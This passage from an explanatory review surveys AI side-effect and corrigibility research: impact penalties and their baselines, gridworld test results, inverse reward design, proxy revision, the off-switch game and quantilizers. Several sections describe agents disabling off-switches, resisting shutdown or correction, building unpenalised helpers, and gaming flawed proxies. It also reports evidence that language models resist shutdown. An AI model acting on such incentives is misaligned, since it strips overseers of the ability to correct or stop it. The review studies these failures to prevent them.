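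The vertical bars in the formula mean that the penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this to discourage agents from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so hiding from its operators increases its ability to pursue almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. But Krakovna and colleagues observe that a penalty on gains can also discourage improvements people want.

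### Three baselines and their faults

Both measures need a baseline, and researchers have found a fault in each of the three main candidates.

The starting-state baseline is how things were when the agent began. Penalising departures from it gives the agent a reason to block changes made by others, which researchers call interference. Krakovna and colleagues describe a conveyor-belt restaurant where a customer is about to eat a dish of sushi. Eating the sushi rules out any other use of it, so an agent penalised for lost options does better by taking the dish off the belt. On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna added that an agent with this incentive might try to control its surroundings to stop people from eliminating options.

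*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) formally defines interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the impact term remains, any course of action scores higher than the default one. In the paper's smallest example, the world moves permanently from one state to another unless the agent prevents it. An agent that values its ability to do future tasks will prevent the change unless tasks that need the new state are much more likely than tasks that need the old one. With a discount factor of 0.99, they must be at least 100 times as likely.

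The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for it. The 2020 paper proves that a method with this baseline creates no incentive to interfere when the outcomes of actions are certain. The proof does not cover chance events. If there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will come in and eat the sushi, the right comparison depends on whether that person was actually going to come.

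The inaction baseline can lead an agent to undo the benefits of its own task. Suppose an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it survives. The agent therefore does best to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting. On AXRP, Daniel Filan gave the larger example of a system that develops a cure for cancer. Cured patients would live longer and do many things they would not otherwise have done, and designers would struggle to write all of those benefits into the reward.

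Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, it will stay safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But this baseline doesn't penalise delayed effects. After the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break even if the agent does nothing more, so the breakage counts as part of the baseline.

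The usual fix is to simulate two futures, one in which the agent acts and one in which it does nothing, with the agent idle afterwards in both. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent loss of options that begins 100 steps later counts about 37 per cent as much as one that begins at once, and one that begins 500 steps later counts less than 1 per cent as much.

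Simulation doesn't fully solve the problem, as the 2020 paper shows with another example. An agent has to go to the shop and opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards doesn't reduce that penalty, because the agent's action is compared with doing nothing, which now leads to a broken vase. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, closing the door would even increase the penalty.

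Because of this example, Krakovna changed her mind about which baseline to use. She and her co-authors had favoured the stepwise baseline in the earlier paper, but the later one recommends a baseline of inaction from the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. She argued on AXRP that the conveyor-belt problem comes partly from a badly designed reward, and would go away if the agent were rewarded for every moment the vase was intact.

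Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three problems with rewarding an agent for keeping its task finished. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore the side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes also has a reason to resist being switched off.

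They suggest separating the means from the results. The agent should be free to undo things it did along the way, such as opening a door, but not things that follow from completing the task, such as the survival of the vase. A causal diagram of the environment could distinguish the two if someone had one and the task had a clear end point. For other tasks, they leave the problem open. Nobody in this literature seems to have a baseline they are happy with, and Krakovna said on AXRP that there may be no elegant one.

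### The gridworld tests

Researchers have tested these designs mainly in gridworlds, small simulated boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The boards are simple enough for a researcher to know exactly what the agent should do.

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tried each measure with each baseline:

- In the box test, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner for good, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The older penalty, based only on returning to the baseline state, failed with every baseline because the agent can't get back to the start either way. Relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure passed with every baseline.
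- In the sushi test, both newer measures passed with the inaction and stepwise baselines. With the starting-state baseline, they made the agent take the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty at all mostly left the sushi alone.
- In the conveyor-belt test, every measure passed with the starting-state and stepwise baselines. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability made the agent put the vase back. An undiscounted version that counted only losses passed, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so cost the agent nothing.
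- In an off-switch test, they tried only the starting-state and inaction baselines. Both newer measures passed with the starting state. With inaction, versions that counted only losses made the agent disable its off-switch, while versions that also counted gains did not.

These results come from favourable conditions. The agent had a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing. The researchers also chose the penalty weight that gave the best average on a hidden performance score. That score accounted for the side effects they wanted to avoid, so a designer who had it wouldn't need an impact penalty.

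Turner and colleagues ran five tests. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person walking back and forth, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Their full method combined the stepwise baseline, a penalty for gains as well as losses, and simulated futures. They then changed one part at a time.

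| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No simulated futures | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Charge for losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
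| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The off-switch column shows how a method that looks only one step ahead misses a large effect. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps, and to pass the test it has to accept shutdown and leave its task unfinished. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which gives a reward of 1 per step. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, disabling the switch now is worth 250 on that goal, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. A method that looks one step ahead penalises the agent only for the difference of 1, whereas a method that simulates the shutdown penalises it far more.

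Relative reachability failed two of the five tests, but Turner and colleagues ran it with an inaction baseline and penalised only losses. They expect it would pass all five with the settings they used for their own method. The table is therefore better evidence about those settings than about whether a penalty should measure states or goals.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) tested a method that rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, which in these settings creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They set the weight of this reward more realistically, by choosing the highest value that still let the agent do its task. Agents using the exact version caused no side effects on the boards it could handle, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. On that puzzle, agents using a neural-network approximation caused 1.04 side effects per run on average,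 compared with 3 for an agent without the method. On a simple board with a vase in the agent's way, agents using the approximation broke the vase about one time in eight.

The tests show that an agent can avoid harms its reward does not include, and they exposed faults that researchers might have missed through theory alone. They give little evidence about effects that spread, because each board holds a few objects and the harm ends when a box gets stuck or a vase breaks. Later researchers got encouraging results in SafeLife, a more complex simulation.

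### When inaction is a poor standard

Most of these designs assume that the agent can safely do nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that if doing nothing would cause a crash, a self-driving car receives no penalty for spilling the passenger's coffee, because the crash would have spilled it too. A designer could replace inaction with a safe policy, such as following the road, but would have to write one for each kind of task.

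A related defect is that the agent in the simulated futures does nothing after its current action, so the estimate for a jump can't include the landing. Lindner and colleagues think the simulation should more closely match what the agent will actually do next.

They also expect trouble in chaotic environments, where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences. Almost anything the agent does there leads to a very different world than doing nothing would. A heavy penalty then stops it from acting at all, and a light one may allow real damage along with harmless variation. The problem gets worse as agents improve, because an agent that predicts more of the consequences of its actions is penalised for more of them. Making the agent worse at prediction would not help, since it needs to foresee side effects to avoid them.

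### Setting the weight

Turner and colleagues say the weight λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think their reward might be, but this doesn't determine what value to use.

A simple calculation shows what the number has to achieve. Let G be the reward for the task and c the reward the agent gives up by taking a careful route. Let T be the measured impact of the careful route and E the extra measured impact of the side effect. The agent prefers the careful route to doing nothing only if λ is below (G − c)/T, and prefers it to the careless route only if λ is above c/E. So the weight has to satisfy

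c/E < λ < (G − c)/T.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and taking care reduces that by 1. If T is 0.3 and E is 0.5, any weight between 2 and 30 works. For a more disruptive task with a subtler side effect, T might be 0.9 and E might be 0.11, and the weight must then be between about 9.1 and 10. If T stays at 0.9 and E falls to 0.1, no weight works.

On AXRP, Krakovna advised starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent begins to do something useful, preferably in simulation. She said that a broad range of weights worked in the box test, but that this may not hold in more complex settings. Lindner and colleagues object that the search can skip the right value, and Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had warned in an earlier proposal that the useful range may be very small. In the narrow case above, a designer who started at 32 and halved the weight each time would go from 16,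 where the agent does nothing, to 8, where it takes the careless route.

This is harder when side effects spread. If a side effect starts small and the measure covers only a short period, E will be too low, and the penalty may fail to deter the agent at any weight that still lets it work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), which extends the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents, also lists the lack of a principled way to choose the weight as one of the original method's limitations.

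### Helpers that the penalty doesn't count

Both measures cover only what the agent itself can still do, so they can miss the impact of another agent that it builds or hands its work to.

Suppose an agent builds a helper that pursues the same task without any penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent incurs a penalty when it switches the helper on. After that, the helper works whether or not the agent does anything, so its actions appear on both sides of every comparison and cancel out. Simulating futures would add the helper's predicted effects to the penalty for switching it on, but only where those effects change what the agent can achieve. The agent would still incur no penalty for the helper destroying things that the agent's auxiliary goals don't depend on.

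The inaction baseline does better in one respect, because the helper wouldn't exist if the agent had done nothing, so its effects never become part of the baseline. But the penalty still counts those effects only if they change the agent's own options. Penalising gains also helps, because an agent with an obedient helper can achieve more. The agent could avoid that penalty by building a helper that takes no orders, or one that obstructs the agent just enough to cancel the gain.

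One reply is to measure the options of everyone affected, which would also give third parties some protection. Designers would then need to know who those people are and what they can do. Another reply is to forbid the agent from creating helpers, but helpers are hard to define, since a scheduled script or a persuaded employee could do the same job. None of the gridworlds above let an agent build anything, so their results don't show how serious the gap is.

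### Good effects and bad ones

The most general objection is that an impact penalty treats good and bad changes alike. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction gives off a little toxic waste and another a lot of harmless oxygen, the penalty favours the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight makes the system shut the plant down and a low one still favours the toxic reaction. If the system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, the penalty would discourage that too.

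A defender could say that relative reachability or attainable utility would measure impact better than mass does, because poison takes away more options than oxygen. That seems right when the options belong to the people nearby. But the formulas count the agent's options, and a plant controller might keep all of its options even after people had abandoned the town around it.

Krakovna credits Armstrong with another example, in which an agent knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but if it is special water that somebody needed, the same physical event is a loss. Krakovna wasn't sure she liked the example, though it fits her view that a useful measure can't be completely neutral about values.

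She doesn't think this defeats the approach, because designers can put some information about preferences into the measure. They could describe the world only as finely as needed to capture the distinctions people care about, or give some future options more weight than others. She hoped that an agent trained on household tasks would learn suitable concepts on its own, though she had not tried this.

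Impact penalties were appealing partly because low impact might be easier to specify than everything people value. If the measure needs human preferences anyway, designers might as well try to learn those preferences directly. Krakovna conceded that the penalty may not be easier to specify, but tentatively suggested that a separate term for impact would at least be easier for people to inspect. Lindner and colleagues are more doubtful. They agree that designers could assign values to different side effects, but those values could be wrong or incomplete in the same way as the original objective.

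This objection is strongest against using a penalty to decide which changes are acceptable. A value-neutral measure could still detect that a large change is coming. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high reading could prompt the system to ask its designer for feedback instead of simply lowering the system's score. The plant controller would then ask about both the toxic waste and the carbon dioxide, if the measure detected both.

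## The view that the objective must stay uncertain and be revised

Some researchers think designers should treat the objective as unfinished. On this view, a written objective is evidence about what people want, and the system should act on it cautiously and accept corrections as its effects appear. Designers then don't have to foresee every feature the objective omits, but they do have to notice harm in time to correct it, which is harder when the harm spreads.

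### The stated objective as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, and she writes a reward that works well on both. Then the robot comes across lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive into it.

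Inverse reward design means working backwards from the reward a designer wrote to the rewards she might have meant. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the true reward the robot could expect to earn in the training environment by following the stated reward, and β is how good Alice is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each reward Alice might have meant. Because the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have led to the same behaviour there. Alice's choice of reward therefore gives the robot no evidence about which she meant.

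Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose, with invented numbers, that crossing a lava square saves time worth 4 points, and the robot thinks the square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will cross to save time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward instead. Crossing is then worth 4 − 10 = −6, so the robot goes around.

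"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in gridworlds where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training map. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when the designer had given them no way to label lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted all terrain into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The robots using inverse reward design had a harder inference to make because the classifier had already sorted the terrain they reasoned from.

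Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect it will need to ask its designer follow-up questions. The method also fails if none of the candidate rewards is close to the true one. Planning for the worst case needs a reference point, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best in their tests, but they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

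The method can also fail when harm builds up slowly, because it treats behaviour in training as evidence of what the designer wanted. If that behaviour was already doing damage she hadn't noticed, the robot would conclude that she approved of it.

### Preferences in the state of the world

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, look for evidence in the robot's surroundings. If a robot finds a fragile vase intact in a room where someone has been walking about, that person probably took care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet next to a paved path. Nobody has told the robot to keep off the carpet, but people have evidently been avoiding it.

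The algorithm considers many rewards that Alice, who lives in the room, might have been pursuing before the robot arrived. For each one, it calculates how likely her actions would have been to put the room in the state the robot finds. It picks the reward that makes this state most likely and adds it to the stated reward, with a weight the designer has to set.

Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with relative reachability and with a simpler penalty on any change to the observed features.

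| Method | Nearby vase | Toy train | Apples | Batteries | Distant vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward only | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Penalty on any change | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Inference from the state | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

In the toy train test, the robot had to avoid stepping on a moving train. Under the simple penalty, it broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket and had to work out that Alice wanted more.

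The battery test bears most directly on the objection that impact penalties treat good and bad changes alike. A train needed a new battery to keep running, but the stated reward covered only reaching a door. Both penalties counted using up a battery as a side effect. Because one battery was already gone and the train was running, the algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and had the robot replace the battery.

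The algorithm failed the distant vase test because Alice had no reason to go near that vase, so its being intact showed nothing about her preferences. It passed when the robot didn't know where Alice had started, because the robot then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

The same gap exists on a much larger scale. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did nothing to put it there. The algorithm therefore wouldn't infer this preference or stop Russell's hypothetical machine from using up the oxygen to clean the oceans. They think this matters little for household robots but may matter for more capable systems. It also matters for effects that spread, since they can reach things nobody has ever had to protect.

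The 2019 algorithm requires a model of how the environment works and a list of features to consider. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the idea with neural networks that simulate backwards from the observed state, but says that information from that state can't completely replace other feedback about the reward.

### Revising the proxy in small steps

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell return to the model in which they proved that fixed proxies fail and let the designer intervene at regular intervals. Each time, the designer can keep the proxy, replace it or turn the system off.

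Regular checks are not enough on their own, because in the worst case the system could ruin an unmentioned feature for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The only safe choice would then be to turn it off immediately, which gains nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it reduces an unmentioned feature only as much as it must to raise the proxy.

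By their Theorem 3, the proxy should include the features with the highest sensitivity, or true utility gained per unit of resources. Within some distance of the current state, any efficient change that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it moves resources from features that currently matter less to features that matter more. For small changes, the gain grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error in estimating it grows with the square of the distance, so the gain is larger than the error if the system doesn't move too far.

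Proposition 4 turns this into a speed limit. True utility keeps rising if

speed of change × time between checks < distance over which the proxy is valid.

A system that works twice as fast needs checks twice as often.

In Neth's example, the world starts with 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, which together use all the available resources. Each additional unit of either takes more resources than the last, so adding a unit of beauty takes fewer than adding a unit of happiness, and the designer makes beauty the proxy.

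| Beauty (the proxy) | Happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.50 | 3.84 | 6.34 |
| 3.00 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 3.50 | 3.12 | 6.62 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

A designer who checks at every row will see at 3.5 that happiness has become the more sensitive feature, and can switch the proxy while true utility is still within 0.03 of its maximum. Waiting until the system has finished leaves the designer with 4.25.

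The improvement guaranteed by Proposition 4 can end before true utility reaches its maximum. In the recommendation site example, where the squares of the four features can add up to no more than 100, suppose three features are at 3 and the fourth is at about 8.5. If the proxy can include only two features, the designer can't identify the two most sensitive, because three are tied. The guarantee then ends at a true utility of about 17.5, below the maximum of 20.

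Proposition 5 solves this by combining revision with impact control. The proxy now includes the most sensitive and the least sensitive features, and the system must hold everything else constant. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and community well-being at 7 each, for a true utility of 16. Trading revenue against community well-being brings both to 5 and raises the total to 18. Trading engagement quality against diversity then raises it to 20, the optimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges on an optimal feasible state if their assumptions hold, but they accept that controlling impact and ensuring efficient, interactive behaviour are both hard in practice.

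### Objections to changing the proxy

Neth argues that these results assume away the reason for using a proxy. Different features matter most at different times, so designers would have to measure every feature. In the example above, the first revision already requires measuring community well-being, which the site's designer left out because it was so hard to measure. Designers also need to know each feature's sensitivity, which depends on true utility. If they could measure all of this, they might not need a proxy.

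He also objects that Proposition 5 requires the system to hold unmentioned features constant, even though nobody may be able to measure them. He further objects that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell again assume compactness, which excludes any true utility with a floor. This last objection seems the weakest, at least against Theorem 3, because the theorem concerns only small changes and its proof doesn't appear to use compactness.

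A defender could reply that people can often tell what currently matters most even if they can't quantify it. A site's users may all know that its comment section has become the main problem. Knowing this helps a designer decide what to fix next, but the system still needs a measure of civility to optimise, and that measure will be another proxy.

Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent proxy failure. He also considers having the system do well on several proxies at once, but they can all still miss a feature that nobody can measure. The set of possible rewards in inverse reward design can miss such a feature too.

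### Keeping options open until the correction arrives

If a system's objective will be corrected later, the system needs a way to decide how to act until then. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model this as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system try to maximise the same reward but only the person knows what it is. In their version, the person reveals the true objective later, and the system can't learn anything about it before then. They compare the system to an Uber driver without a customer, who does best to wait somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

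They prove that the best behaviour before the correction maximises the sum of two quantities. One is the reward the system expects to earn before the correction, averaged over the objectives the person might have. The other is its expected ability to achieve the true objective afterwards. If the correction has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the system can score every state s by

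R′(s) = (1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average value of doing its best from s.

Suppose p is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.99. A state from which the system could earn a reward of 1 per step forever has a value of 100, so it adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the score. An expected reward of 1 in the current step adds 0.99, so keeping options open counts for about as much as immediate reward.

This helps with the previous section's problem that nobody knew how to set the weight of an impact penalty. Turner and colleagues show that penalising lost ability with a weight of p/(1 − p) produces the same behaviour. If designers expect to correct the system after about 100 steps, p and the weight are both about 0.01. The derivation doesn't exactly reproduce any existing penalty, and Turner and colleagues say that choosing a baseline is still more a matter of judgement than of science.

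Turner and colleagues tested the attainable-utility penalty by this standard in two gridworlds. After an agent had acted for ten steps, they graded it on its reward so far and on how well it could still do on an objective it had never seen. Across 1,000 random objectives, the agent with the penalty beat an ordinary agent 780 times in the gridworld with a crate that could get stuck in a corner, but only 493 times in the one with a person walking back and forth. The researchers don't know why the results differed.

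Correction is much easier in the model than it usually is, because the person knows the complete true objective and can communicate it in one step, and the system can't affect when that happens. Turner and colleagues warn that a system that values its own abilities might prevent people from correcting it, or go somewhere hard to reach. They also note that designers may find it hard to specify the range of objectives that people might have.

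### Whether the system would accept correction

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action that would be worth U to the person. Only the person knows U. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting immediately is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average. Deferring to a person who always decides correctly is worth 7 on average, because the person blocks the action whenever it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

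But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Suppose the person in the example above decides correctly with probability q. Deferring is then worth 7q − 6(1 − q), which is better than acting if q is above about 0.54. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, deferring is better only if q is above about 0.90. A robot that is certain about U will defer only to someone who never makes mistakes, so an overconfident robot is dangerous even if it is trying to help.

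*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates people's preferences from what they communicate. When people are not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about their preferences.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons why uncertainty might not be enough. The first is that an AI agent might not value learning. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects to lose by getting free information before it decides, but agents with other decision rules may refuse it. For example, a robot that plans for the worst case, as in the lava tests, would rather switch itself off than defer to a person who might wrongly approve the action. Switching off is safe when doing nothing is safe, but it doesn't let the person decide.

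His other reason is that a value-learning agent might not learn people's actual preferences. Someone may press the switch by accident or because they have misunderstood the plan. An agent that allows for this has less reason to defer.

Neth cites some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, though he says it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still thinks getting AI systems to accept being switched off is arguably easier than finding the best proxy for every state of the world.

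### Corrections to effects that spread

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees don't cover cascades. The speed limit in Proposition 4 applies to changes the system makes, but a cascade continues without further action by the system. A cascade also violates the efficiency assumption. When friendly commenters leave a site because others have left, true utility falls without any gain in the proxy.

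Revision works only if people can see the harm, trace it to the system, and undo or at least stop it before it outweighs the benefit. They may have little time to do this. In the report's earlier illustration, a new ranking brings a benefit of 5 and an initial harm of 1. Suppose the designers notice the harm once it totals 3 and need two more rounds to agree on a correction that stops it. If each round of harm is 0.9 times the last, they notice in the fourth round and stop the harm after the sixth, at about 4.7, so the change is still slightly worthwhile. If each round is 1.1 times the last, they notice in the third round and stop the harm after the fifth, at about 6.1, which is more than the benefit.

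Tracing the harm to its cause may take longer than noticing it. Neth points out that true utility can fall because of hostile agents or natural disasters even while the system is making a positive contribution. People who blame the system for every decline will turn off useful systems, but if they wait for proof, they may lose the few rounds in which a correction would have been easy. Their corrections may also be unreliable if the system has changed what people want, a problem discussed in a later section.

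Restoring the old ranking may not bring back the people who left, and others may keep leaving because of their absence. With a growth factor of 0.9, the harm then approaches 10 however quickly the designers act after the first round. An off switch doesn't help either, because turning off the ranking system doesn't repair the comment section.

Turner and colleagues' approach could in principle prevent this kind of loss, because a system that expects its objective to be corrected has a reason to avoid damage it couldn't repair later. The system would need to predict the cascade and have a good idea of what people might turn out to care about. If it averaged over random objectives, as in the gridworld tests, it would give objectives that favour an empty comment section as much weight as those that favour a lively one.

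## The view that the remedy is to optimise less

Optimising a flawed proxy often brings most of its benefit early. In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the first step of optimising happiness alone raised true utility almost to its maximum, and every later step lowered it. A designer who had stopped after the first step would have come close to the best possible result without measuring beauty.

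Supporters of this view would keep the imperfect proxy and limit how strongly the system optimises it. Designers have to decide what to limit and how strictly, and both decisions are harder when side effects spread.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such limit in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected score. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as the actions a person might ordinarily take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

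Suppose ordinary behaviour would choose action a with probability p(a). The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction and scales up what remains, so it chooses a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times its harm. No probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so the sum can't either:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

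This covers harms nobody has thought of, because the proof uses no facts about them except that harm is never negative.

With q at 0.01, the factor is 100. Suppose that once in every 10,000 tasks, an office worker deletes a file that a colleague needed. A quantilizer imitating such workers will do this at most once in every 100 tasks, whereas a maximiser might do it every time if deleting files improved its score. The quantilizer reaches that rate only if all the harmful deletions fall in the top 1 per cent by score. If deletions are unrelated to the score, its rate stays at one in 10,000.

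MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by increasing some other terminal illness. People almost never try this, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, however well it scores. An old objection to systems that settle for "good enough" is that building a maximiser is a very effective way to get a good enough result. For the same reason as in the cancer example, a quantilizer will rarely delegate to a maximiser if its base distribution gives that action a very low probability. This protection weakens if handing work to powerful AI systems becomes common.

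Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on harm achieves a higher expected score. This leaves the choice of q. In Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, true utility is the proxy score plus a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part can only be harmful, and ordinary behaviour loses k to it on average, then

true utility ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

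The scores below are invented, and k is 0.02.

| q | Average proxy score | Hidden harm, at most | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 5.0 | 0.02 | 4.98 |
| 0.1 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 2 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 8.5 | 20 | −11.5 |

The best guarantee comes from fairly mild optimisation. Finding the right amount requires an estimate of k, the average harm that ordinary behaviour does in ways the designers didn't write down.

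Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but its proxy rewarded being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to keep moving forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, and a maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could get a high score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

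Quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer did much better than plain imitation with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and at pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines, which is generous given that it clearly beat imitation on only one task.

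### When ordinary behaviour does harm

The bound on a quantilizer is a multiple of the harm that ordinary behaviour does, so it is reassuring only to the extent that ordinary behaviour is safe. But a habit that is harmless in a few people can be harmful when millions of copies of a system have it.

If a clinic's phone line can handle 100 calls a day, one patient ringing to check on a test result delays almost nobody. The measured harm is close to zero, and 100 times that is still close to zero. But if AI assistants start ringing on behalf of every patient each morning, the line jams. Optimising less doesn't help, because even a perfect imitator with q at 1 would make the same calls. The harm comes from the number of callers, which was held fixed in the estimate.

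Copies can also produce harmful combinations that people almost never produce. Suppose 1 per cent of ordinary replies on a video site are rude, and a newcomer leaves for good only if the first three replies are all rude. If three people reply independently, this happens to one newcomer in a million. Now suppose three quantilizers write the replies, with q set to 0.01 and clicks as the proxy, and rude replies get the most clicks. The top 1 per cent of replies are then all rude, so every newcomer leaves. Each quantilizer has made rudeness 100 times as likely, which its bound permits, but together they have made a newcomer's departure a million times as likely.

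The factor stays at 100 if harms add up across decisions, but grows to 100ⁿ when a harm depends on n decisions going wrong together. A designer could instead quantilize whole sets of replies, choosing from the top 1 per cent of all possible triples, which would cut the risk to at most one in 10,000. But somebody has to control all three systems, and copies on a real site may belong to different companies. MIRI notes a version of this problem for a single agent, since quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

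Hidden benefits also cause problems for quantilizers. The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* considers actions whose complex downstream effects could turn out extremely well or extremely badly. In an invented example, 1 per cent of ordinary actions set off a cascade that does 100 units of harm and another 1 per cent set off one that does 100 units of good, so ordinary behaviour does no net harm. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 might choose only from the harmful group and lose 100 units each time. If the hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitating the base distribution exactly offers any guarantee. If losses are limited but benefits aren't, either full optimisation or plain imitation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer.

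Cascades also make ordinary harm hard to estimate. A cascade with a growth factor r below 1 causes 1/(1 − r) times its initial harm in total. If r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, one cascade in a hundred causes more than 100 times its initial harm. A designer who studied 50 cascades would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing none that large, and would greatly underestimate k.

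### Limits on drift from a reference model

Developers of language models already limit optimisation in a related way. They restrict how far the optimised model may drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training on human preferences. They usually measure drift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, averaged over the new model's responses. If every response the new model gives is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

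The simplest way to optimise within such a limit is best-of-n sampling. The reference model writes n responses, and a reward model, the network that predicts which responses people prefer, picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n,

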